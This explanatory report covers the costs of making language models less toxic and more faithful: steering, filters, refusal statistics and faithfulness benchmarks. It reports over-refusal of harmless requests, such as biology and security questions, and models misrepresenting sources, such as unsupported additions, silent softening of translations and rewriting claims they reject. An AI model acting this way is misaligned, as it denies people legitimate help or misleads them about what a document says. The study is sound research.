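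In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three guardrails (language models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on single sentences from the web. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and considered the harm of keeping or removing each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that called a character a "baby dyke", a phrase that can be affectionate or insulting.

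These percentages are not general rates of false alarms. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students could keep a sentence they found offensive. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their decisions.

Word lists flag harmless text and miss toxic text. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Some of that gap may be due to differences between their source pages. A list of slurs flagged only 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively, because it had no terms specific to transgender people. The list of sexual terms can flag a sex educator's advice because of a single word, and the list of slurs can miss an insult that its compilers left out.

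A developer could make toxic output extremely rare by blocking every sentence that might offend someone. But this filter would also over-refuse, blocking text such as a victim's statement to a tribunal.

### How toxicity differs from falsehood

Toxicity is partly a statistical problem, like a birthday missing from a model's training data. A developer can find the one correct date, supply it to the model and check the answer. With toxicity, models and filters have few examples of rare forms of abuse and often lack the context to interpret a sentence. More data and context would reduce the resulting errors.

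The three guardrails share no agreed standard for what counts as harmful. Their developers use different lists of harms, so their verdicts differ. Two of them agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Meta's Llama Guard agreed less with each of them, at 0.34 and 0.30. Alibaba's guardrail has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on context or policy.

With enough data, a classifier could predict exactly which replies would offend Ana, Ben or Chloe, the three raters in the earlier example, but it couldn't determine whether one rater's objection is enough to make a reply toxic.

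## What does reducing toxicity cost?

Developers could make toxic output rarer by steering models harder, filtering more of their text or training them to refuse more requests. They hold back because these measures also affect harmless text. A model can become less fluent, work less well for some groups than for others, or refuse reasonable requests.

### Steering and fluency

In the experiment with 4chan data, steering a model's internal numbers further from the toxic direction made its text less toxic but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off at a range of steering strengths.

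To find the toxic directions, Singh and colleagues first had a model continue 2,000 openings that tend to draw toxic text, and scored each continuation for toxicity with a classifier. Then they deleted one token at a time and scored the text again. If deleting a token lowered the score enough, they labelled it toxic. Just before a model chooses a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers that represents the text so far. For each toxic token, they calculated which change to this list would raise the token's probability fastest. A few directions accounted for much of the change across all the toxic tokens.

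While the model writes, the method removes part of whatever lies along those directions. If h is the list of numbers and Ph is the part of it along the toxic directions, the model continues with

h − βPh,

where β is the strength of the intervention, from just above 0 up to 1. Suppose the list had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the first one represented toxicity. A strength of 0.5 would change the list to (1.5, 4), and a strength of 1 would change it to (0, 4).

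Singh and colleagues prove that this subtraction leaves the model's predictions unchanged if the text has no component along the toxic directions. But toxicity overlaps with other concepts, so harmless text usually has such a component, and subtracting it makes the model's predictions on that text worse.

Researchers usually measure this damage with perplexity, which is e raised to the average value of −ln p per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.71 on Wikipedia articles. As Singh and colleagues raised β, toxicity fell steadily. Perplexity stayed close to its original level up to a β of about 0.7, then rose sharply.

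The researchers settled on a steering strength of 0.5. At that level, Mistral-7B's average toxicity on difficult openings fell from 50.4 to 31.4 out of 100, and its perplexity rose by 19%, to 9.19. They conclude that toxicity fell "without increasing perplexity", but their results contradict this. On a version of Mistral-7B with further training, a similar reduction came with a 36% rise in perplexity. The method had almost no effect on GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge barely changed for any of the models, so steering at this strength seems to damage a model's wording more than its ability to answer questions.

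Singh and colleagues avoided some of the damage by steering only when a classifier predicted toxicity. Mistral-7B's toxicity fell further, to 28.6, and its perplexity rose only to 8.58. The result depends on the classifier, which will sometimes trigger steering on harmless text.

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) limited the damage differently, by steering only a few of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. They estimated how strongly toxicity depended on each head, looking for heads whose signal made text toxic when present and harmless when absent. They then shifted the output of the highest-scoring heads by the average difference between those heads' activity on toxic sentences and on polite paraphrases of them.

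At moderate strength, this reduced toxicity with very little loss of quality. On one set of prompts, steering 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B cut average toxicity from 0.25 to 0.18, while perplexity stayed at 13.0. The table shows results on a second set of prompts, including at higher steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
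|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | – | 0.48 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.36 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 10 | 0.23 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.01 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | None | – | 0.31 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.29 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.05 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

Perplexity here measures how badly the original model predicts what the steered model writes, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Singh and colleagues. It should rise somewhat even if the writing is good, because where the original model would probably have written an insult, any polite word is less likely. The fluency ratings are therefore better evidence of damage, and they collapse in the two rows where toxicity comes close to zero. The collapse can also be sudden. With 18 heads, Mistral-7B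 was nearly undamaged at a strength of 2 and mostly incoherent at 5.

Incoherent text gets a low toxicity score because it rarely contains insults. In an example from Singh and colleagues, steered Mistral-7B responds to a hostile opening by repeating "I'm a writer" three times, and the text scores 0.0007 for toxicity. The unsteered model's response is also repetitive, but it contains swearing.

Wang and colleagues also had two people rate 60 outputs without telling them which method had produced each one. Steering 36 heads in LLaMA-3-8B at a strength of 5 lowered the toxicity rating from 0.240 to 0.184 and fluency from 1.89 to 1.79. The toxicity difference amounts to three or four toxic outputs out of 60, which is consistent with the automatic scores but too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

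### African-American English and mentions of minorities

An average perplexity can hide much greater damage to the language of particular groups. The classic demonstration is by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium:

- They trained the model further on non-toxic comments.
- They used PPLM, the steering method that Welbl and colleagues also tested.
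- They used GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained for the purpose.
- They generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

All four used comments from news sites that crowd workers had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Xu and colleagues left out the comments the workers disagreed on most.

They then measured perplexity on several sets of tweets. One set contained non-toxic tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and another contained equivalents of those tweets in African-American English. A third had 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They left the fourth method out of this test because it chooses among finished texts, which doesn't change the model's probabilities.

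Detoxification raised perplexity on toxic tweets, as intended, but also on all the harmless ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest setting, that ratio approached 400.

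Perplexity has no upper limit and rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to words that appear, so that figure doesn't mean the model wrote 400 times worse. GeDi's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison.

Human ratings are easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues had the models continue the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, then had three crowd workers compare each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but raters found all of them less fluent than the original except the one with further training. More than 80% of the raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the opening.

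The detoxified models' text was consistently lower in quality after openings in African-American English. One of GeDi's continuations began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The difference was largest for relevance, because the models tended to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often after African-American English openings as after White-Aligned English ones.

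Xu and colleagues trace the problem to two faults in the labelled comments. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, so some labels are wrong. The second fault arises even when the labels are correct, because a lot of abuse is about minorities. Suppose 30 of every 100 comments with the word "Muslim" are toxic, compared with 8 of every 100 other comments. A classifier can improve its predictions by treating the word as a sign of toxicity, although 70 of every 100 comments containing it are harmless. A model steered by this classifier will avoid the word, and stronger steering will increase the effect. The false alarms over the word "gay" that Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found in the same year fit this explanation.

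When a model is made less toxic, people who speak African-American English may have to switch dialects to get a useful answer. The model may also avoid whole subjects. Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could talk about Christianity but not Islam.

Part of the damage came from training the methods on news comments but testing them on tweets. This mismatch may have been worse for African-American English if the news comments contained little of it. GPT-2 is also tiny by today's standards, and developers now train chatbots very differently, so the 2021 figures can't be applied to current models.

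The cause Xu and colleagues identified still exists, though. In tests by Stranisci and colleagues this year, a filter based on sexual terms flagged sentences about transgender people far more often than sentences about cisgender people. A model with a low overall refusal rate could still refuse harmless requests in one dialect more often than in another. If 2% of harmless test requests were in African-American English and the model refused 5% of those, the refusals would add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate.

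### Refusals of harmless requests

A model or filter that refuses abusive requests will also refuse some harmless ones that resemble them, such as a novelist's request for a bigoted character's lines. Even an accurate filter can refuse more harmless requests than abusive ones, for the same reason that most of a toxicity classifier's flags are wrong when toxicity is rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is abusive, and a filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 requests.

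| | Abusive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 |
| Allowed | 5 | 98,901 |

The filter flags 1,094 requests, of which 999 (91%) are harmless. Its developer could raise the score at which it flags a request. If the filter then caught 80% of the abuse and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, it would wrongly flag about 900 fewer requests and let through 15 more abusive ones. The change is worthwhile unless letting through one abusive request does at least as much harm as about 60 wrong refusals.

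Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how recent Claude models responded to single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Most of the models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The highest rate was 1.54%, for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic counts a response to a harmful request as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm. It later ran the same kind of test on Claude Fable 5.1. It tested both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 through the API, which other developers use, and on its own site, claude.ai.

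| Model | Where | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | API | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

These tests left out the extra filters that Anthropic uses in practice, so users may see more refusals than the table shows. The averages also cover subjects such as illegal drugs and eating disorders, so they don't measure refusals of hateful content alone. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. The grading was also strict. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to give the dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely, and Anthropic counted such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

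Anthropic gives no separate rate for hateful content but describes how Opus 5 behaved. In tests on extremism and hate, Opus 5 replied to extremist claims with relevant law or research more often than its predecessor did. Such a reply avoids both abuse and a flat refusal, so a legitimate user loses less. Across several subjects, however, Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Refusing all such requests would stop people who use a story as a pretext, but it would also stop novelists. A model can also soften a text it is asked to translate, without saying so, instead of openly refusing, which makes the translation unfaithful.

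### Better models still need a threshold

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" by handling more unsafe requests safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. If that is right, making a model safer doesn't always mean it will refuse more harmless requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took harmful requests from difficult real conversations and ran the tests without its additional filters. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add needless or judgemental warnings. In separate tests that combined text with images, Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

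OpenAI built the harmful set around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which may exaggerate the improvement. If two equally good models fail on different requests, the second will look better on a test made up of requests that the first one failed. OpenAI also warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

However, Anthropic's figures support the general claim. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handled more harmful requests safely than Opus 5 and refused fewer harmless ones. A model can improve on both measures if it gets better at telling a novelist from a harasser. Similarly, a model that gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones can give fewer wrong answers without withholding more right ones.

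The same table shows that developers still have to choose a threshold. Its two Fable 5.1 rows are for the same model, with and without the claude.ai system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt's safety instructions reduced unsafe responses to harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If half of all requests were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about 14 unsafe responses for each harmless request it caused the model to refuse. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, it would cause about 70 wrong refusals for each unsafe response it prevented. The figure of 70 is probably too high for ordinary use, because the harmless test requests were all on sensitive subjects and most everyday requests aren't. Even with a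 better model, someone would have to decide how many wrong refusals are acceptable to prevent one abusive message.

### Refusals about dangerous knowledge

Many of the refusals that users complain about concern knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, not toxicity. Anthropic found that wrong refusals by Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Counting these refusals as a side effect of preventing insults would overstate how many wrong refusals preventing insults causes.

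Developers have good reason to set a stricter threshold for dangerous knowledge. An insult that gets through usually harms a few people, whereas help with a biological weapon could harm a great many. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced those models in June and described safeguards that passed some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards to be cautious. They took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes on harmless requests.

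The burden on specialists was much heavier than that average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work with possible harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

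In cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refused more harmless ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, but Anthropic kept them stricter than Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

Developers can also set different thresholds for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI instead trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users already flagged as potentially dangerous.

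The base-rate example shows why this can help. Suppose 1 in 10 requests from the flagged users is abusive, instead of 1 in 1,000. Of 1,000 requests, the same filter would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9. About 9% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 91% among users in general.

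## Why do answers depart from the source they are given, and what does closer adherence cost?

A model that summarises an article has every fact it needs in its input, so gaps in its training data can't explain why the summary departs from the article. One cause is training on summaries that contain outside facts. Knowledge stored in the model can also compete with the document, and errors become more common as documents get longer. Even a short summary requires inferences, some of which go too far. (Safety training can also lead a model to soften or drop parts of a source, which is a matter for the next section.)

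### Summaries that contain outside facts

Researchers collected 226,711 online BBC news articles and used each article's opening sentence, which introduces the story, as a reference summary of the text below it. But journalists often put a fact in the opening sentence and don't repeat it, so many of these summaries contain information that the rest of the article lacks.

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues measured the effect by having four models, all trained on this collection, summarise 500 of its articles in one sentence each. Three annotators compared every summary, and the journalist's own sentence, with the article. Between 73% and 79% of the models' summaries contained words that all three annotators marked as unsupported, and so did 77% of the journalists' sentences. A model that imitates such sentences learns to include something from outside the article in most summaries, but it often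 has to guess the extra fact, which the journalist knew.

When annotators checked the models' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google, they found over 90% of the additions false. Of the summaries by the best model, which had first been trained on a large body of other text, 73.1% were unfaithful and only 7.8% were unfaithful but true, or about one in nine of the unfaithful ones. This standard was strict, because a summary counted as true only if all three annotators found everything in it correct.

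Faulty examples can't explain all the errors, because between 17% and 20% of the models' summaries misrepresented something in the article, compared with 7% of the journalists' sentences. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example from another model. An article reported the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on 5 March 1898. Using only words from the article, the model wrote that she had died on that date.

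Durmus and colleagues also compared versions of the same model trained on different summaries. One version learned from CNN and Daily Mail highlights, which stay close to the wording of their articles, and annotators judged its sentences faithful 95% of the time. For the version trained on the BBC sentences, the figure was 61%, and the annotators disagreed with one another much more often. Mistakes in freely worded summaries therefore seem to be more common and harder to spot.

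All these models are tiny by today's standards, so their error rates are out of date. But the cause of those errors can still arise whenever a developer trains a model on answers with facts from outside the supplied document.

### Stored knowledge against the document

A chatbot that answers questions about a company's handbook can draw on the handbook or on what it learned in training. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested how well 39 open models distinguish between these sources. They built 3,344 questions, each with two nearly identical documents, one containing the answer and the other lacking the key fact. They told the models to answer only from the document they were given, and to reply "I don't know" if it didn't contain the answer.

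In 35 of the 39 models, answering when the key fact was missing was a much more common error than declining when it was present. The table shows results for five models. The last two columns give the share of replies that matched the document. Both use the same questions, but one uses an accurate document and the other uses a version in which a false statement replaces the true answer.

| Model | Answered without the fact | Declined despite the fact | Matched accurate document | Matched altered document |
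|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 57% | 2% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 28% | 6% | 88% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% | 85% | 42% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 17% | 18% | 83% | 41% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12% | 48% | 59% | 24% |

Gemma 4 declined only slightly more often with the altered documents, 13% of the time instead of 9%, but the share of its replies that gave some other answer rose from 6% to 45%. The questions were the same, so this rise probably comes from the clash between the document and what the model had learned. The instructions ruled out correcting a false document, even if that might seem helpful. A model that makes such corrections could also override a company's handbook that is right where the public web is out of date.

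Every model also sometimes gave the correct answer when the document no longer contained it. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but in most model families the larger models did this more often, which fits with their having more stored knowledge. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It doubled the rate of these answers for Qwen3.6-27B but nearly halved it for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

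Further training can make a model follow its document more closely. After Llama-3.1-8B had trained on matched pairs like those in the test, it answered without the key fact on 18% of the questions that needed several pieces of evidence, down from 57%. It also declined 11% of the questions it could have answered, up from 7%. The improvement was large compared with the rise in needless refusals, but the training pairs came from the same kinds of sources as the test. A larger share of unanswerable questions in training made models decline more answerable ones.

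The pairing was essential. In another run, all the answerable training questions needed a single fact and all the unanswerable ones needed several. The model then declined to answer 96% of the answerable questions that needed several facts. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the document contained the answer.

### Long documents and recent error rates

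Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, launched a new test of summaries in late 2025. It uses about 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Its own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinations.

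The lowest rate at launch was 3.3%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The lowest rates are the least certain, because if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of faithful summaries, those errors would make up more than half of a 3.3% rate.

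Rates were higher for technical texts than for simple ones, and generally rose with the length of the article. Models may handle details less accurately in long texts, but Vectara's length rule could produce this second trend by itself, because a longer article allows a longer summary, with more statements that could be wrong. If each sentence had a 1% chance of error, independently of the others, about 5% of five-sentence summaries would contain an error, compared with about 39% of fifty-sentence summaries.

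FaithJudge, a second test from 2025, covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), its LLM judge works from a pool of hallucinations that people have annotated. *Averaging Bias* found that annotators tend to pass a summary when most of it is faithful, so a judge that learns from them may be lenient too. The selected hallucination rates in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) range from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. FaithJudge's code is in Vectara's public repository, so it isn't a fully independent check on Vectara's other test.

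### Inferences that a short answer needs

To be both faithful and useful, some answers must state something that no source states. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether two films' directors come from the same country. One source describes Enrique Dawi as an Argentine director, and another describes Reg Traviss as British. The answer is no, but neither source states it. A system that only quotes the sources leaves the user to infer the answer, as would a model that obeyed an instruction to infer nothing.

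That inference is safe, but others are less so. Another request was to explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader. According to the quoted sources, the church emphasises shared authority, and a convention of bishops and deputies governs it. The sample answer ends "They work together to make sure everyone agrees." Worledge and colleagues present the answer as adding nothing to its sources. But the simpler wording introduced a claim that the sources don't support, since an assembly can share authority and still decide by majority vote.

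### A program that is always faithful

A program that returns the whole article word for word makes none of these errors, because it adds, changes and omits nothing. So no one can prove that every program must be unfaithful, just as a program that outputs only "I don't know" means no one can prove that every program must give false answers. But a copy of the article is useless as a summary, so the question is how much brevity, rewording and synthesis a developer must give up to make errors rarer.

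Copying can even get the best score on tests of faithfulness. A program that copied the first fifth of every article would stay within Vectara's length limit and, if the detector made no mistakes, have a hallucination rate of zero. Maynez and colleagues noticed the same weakness in an automatic measure of whether a summary follows from its document, because the first sentence of a document always follows from it.

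Google's FACTS Grounding test makes it harder to score well by copying the source. It requires a long answer that is accurate to a supplied document and also does what the user asked, which a copied passage seldom would (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). But the headline score in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages this test with three others, on images, stored knowledge and web search. A model that scored 90% on grounding and 50% on each of the others would get 60%, the same as a model that scored 60% on all four.

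### Comparing models that copy equally often

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a way to tell whether a method makes a model more faithful or only makes it copy more. They measured copying in news headlines as the share of words that also appear in the source sentence.

They sorted the training headlines into four groups by this share and trained a separate copy of the same model on each group. Crowd workers then judged the headlines that each copy wrote for 200 articles.

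| Training headlines | Words from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Most reworded quarter | 50% | 72% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% |
| Least reworded quarter | 87% | 89% |

These four points form a curve of faithfulness against abstractiveness, the degree of rewording. None of the four models was specially trained to be faithful, so the curve shows how much faithfulness a developer can gain just by choosing examples that copy more. The gain shrinks as copying increases. Each extra point of copying added about 0.7 points of faithfulness between the most reworded quarter and the next, but less than 0.2 between the last two quarters.

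A new method is an improvement only if it lies above this curve, meaning it beats an ordinary model that copies just as much. The next table shows the results of this test for a model trained on all the headlines and for three methods of improving it. The fourth column gives the curve's height, estimated by drawing straight lines between its points.

| Method | Words from the source | Judged faithful | Curve at the same level | Difference |
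|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Dependency checks | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and the dependency method ignores words that an automatic checker marks as unsupported. Both score three or four points higher than ordinary training, but a model trained on headlines that copied more would have done at least as well. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method, takes one headline from each of the four models and picks the most reworded one that a classifier labels as faithful. It is the only method above the curve, but with only 200 articles, its lead of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

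The curve is not a fixed limit. When Ladhak and colleagues used the crowd workers' verdicts to pick the best of the four headlines for each article, 98% of the verdicts on the chosen headlines were "faithful", and only 64% of the headlines' words came from the source. The 98% is inflated because they used the same verdicts to choose the headlines and to score them. Still, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline for nearly every article. The difficulty was in recognising it, and a model that has to decide when to abstain has a similar difficulty in judging its own answers.

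Vectara's ranking lists each model's hallucination rate and average summary length, but not how much the model copied from the source. Flash-Lite's lower rate (3.3%, against 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro) could therefore mean that the smaller model is more careful, or only that it stays closer to the original wording.

### From quotation to free synthesis

Worledge and colleagues studied what readers gain and lose as an assistant moves away from its sources. They had GPT-4 answer questions in several styles, all based on the same source passages:

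- quotations joined by a few linking words
- a paraphrase of those quotations
- a condensed answer that may draw conclusions but should add nothing to the sources
- a free synthesis that may add claims of its own

They compared these with a plain list of excerpts, with GPT-4 answers for which other software found citations afterwards, and with the 2024 version of Google's Gemini. Thirty-one crowd workers rated the answers to 480 questions, including some that were medical and some that needed several sources.

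The freest answers were rated as much as 200% more useful than the excerpts. (The ratings ran from 1 to 3, where a rise of 200% would be the largest possible, so the percentage may come from rescaled scores.) But the share of sentences fully supported by their citations fell by as much as half, and readers took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did with quotations. Paraphrasing alone increased checking time by more than 40%, and it did not make answers seem more useful on medical questions or questions that needed several sources.

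Usefulness improved most in the condensed answers. Asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoting system strung together nine quotations, including one about how a device pricks the finger. The condensed answer took four sentences. However, usefulness here means raters' opinion of an answer, and they often had no way to tell whether a confident medical answer was correct.

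Some of the loss in checkability came from how the systems worked rather than from free wording itself. Gemini's answers were about as useful as the condensed ones, but citations fully supported only 15% of its sentences, compared with more than 75% for the condensed answers. The condensed answers started from chosen quotations, whereas Gemini could add citations after writing. Like the citation tests by Fan and colleagues, these figures measure how well a reader can check an answer, not how often it is wrong.

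Worledge and colleagues recommend different styles of answer for different uses, with more quotation where the stakes are high. An aircraft mechanic who needs the exact wording of a manual may accept a clumsy answer that is quick to check, but someone who wants a rough idea of how a church is organised may not.

### Quotations that software guarantees

A language model generates the words inside quotation marks token by token, as it does any other text, so a quotation can differ from its source. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prevent this by restricting which tokens the model can choose.

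The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, software looks up which tokens can follow the bracketed text in the supplied documents and sets the probability of every other token to zero, except the closing bracket. If a document contains "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "[August", the software allows "2" but not "15", unless "August 15" also appears in the documents. After the closing bracket, the model writes freely again.

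In tests with three small open models, 98% to 100% of the bracketed passages matched a document exactly. The few failures seem to come from tokens that join the bracket to a letter, such as "[S", which don't switch the restriction on. A developer could presumably forbid those tokens. With only an instruction to quote, the same models' share of exact matches fell as low as 37% on one set of medical questions.

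Fluency fell slightly, and on average the answers resembled the reference answers about as closely as before. The time per answer roughly doubled, from about 1.4 seconds to 2.9, and rose to around 6 seconds for the longest documents.

However, the guarantee covers only the text inside the brackets. "The Space Race ended on [August 2, 1955]" would pass, although the race began on that date. A quotation can also start in the middle of a source sentence, so a model could quote "[the valve is safe]" from "We can't confirm that the valve is safe." An exact quotation can also be the wrong one. On questions about aviation and space, the restriction raised Mistral-Nemo's share of exact quotations from 76% to 98%, but the model quoted the correct answer no more often. When the researchers added four irrelevant passages to its input, it quoted the correct answer 26% of the time with the restriction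 and 30% without it.

### Three accurate quotations

A stricter system could quote only whole sentences and write nothing of its own. Every sentence in its summaries would then be in the source, but the summaries could still mislead. Suppose a report on the trial of a painkiller has 40 sentences, including these five:

- Pain fell in 62% of the patients who took the drug.
- Pain fell in 61% of the patients who took a placebo.
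- No patient died during the trial.
- Most patients said they would take the drug again.
- Nine of the 200 patients on the drug developed liver damage.

A summary quotes three of the report's 40 sentences, the ones about the 62%, the absence of deaths and the patients who would take the drug again. A reader will conclude that the drug works and is safe, but the full report shows that it did hardly better than a placebo and may have damaged nine people's livers. A checker that compares each sentence of the summary with the report would find nothing wrong, because it would pass any three sentences quoted from the report.

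A summary made up of three sentences from a 40-sentence report is still unfaithful if the missing sentences reverse the conclusion, because unfaithfulness includes suppressing content without saying so. Every summary leaves things out, so the omissions that matter are those that change what a reader would conclude. Noting that the summary contains only three of the 40 sentences would tell readers that something is missing, but not that it reverses the conclusion.

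Adding the sentences about the placebo and the liver damage would correct the impression, but the system would have to judge which of the 37 omitted sentences matter, which depends partly on the reader. A patient with a liver condition needs to know about the ninth case of liver damage more than the average fall in pain, while a hospital's buyer may first want to know how the drug compared with the placebo. Returning the full report would avoid that judgement, but the reader would have to read 40 sentences instead of three.

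## When does reducing one fault make another worse?

Suppose a leaflet says babies are safest sleeping on their stomachs. This is false, and stomach sleeping raises the risk of sudden infant death. If a health official asks a model what the leaflet recommends, a faithful summary repeats the dangerous advice. A summary that recommends back sleeping gives correct advice, but the official will conclude that the leaflet is harmless. Offensive documents raise the same problem. If a manager asks what is in an abusive letter and the model leaves out the threats, the answer is misleading.

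Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often models rewrite documents in this way. They built 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study. Models accept one claim, such as that babies should sleep on their backs, and reject the other, which conflicts with it. The researchers asked 22 model checkpoints (saved versions of models, some from intermediate stages of training) to summarise each document in one sentence. An LLM judge then labelled the summaries.

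Their main measure is the gap between the shares of accepted and rejected claims that a model reports faithfully. Every checkpoint reported at least 94% of the accepted claims faithfully, so the gap isn't due to a general inability to summarise. It ranged from 3.8 percentage points, for a version of the open model Tulu-3 8B trained without safety examples, to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the gap in points for six checkpoints. The safety topics are health, scientific misinformation and prejudice, and the contested topics are history, politics and open scientific questions.

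| Model | All topics | Safety | Facts and maths | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, no safety examples | 3.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26.1 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
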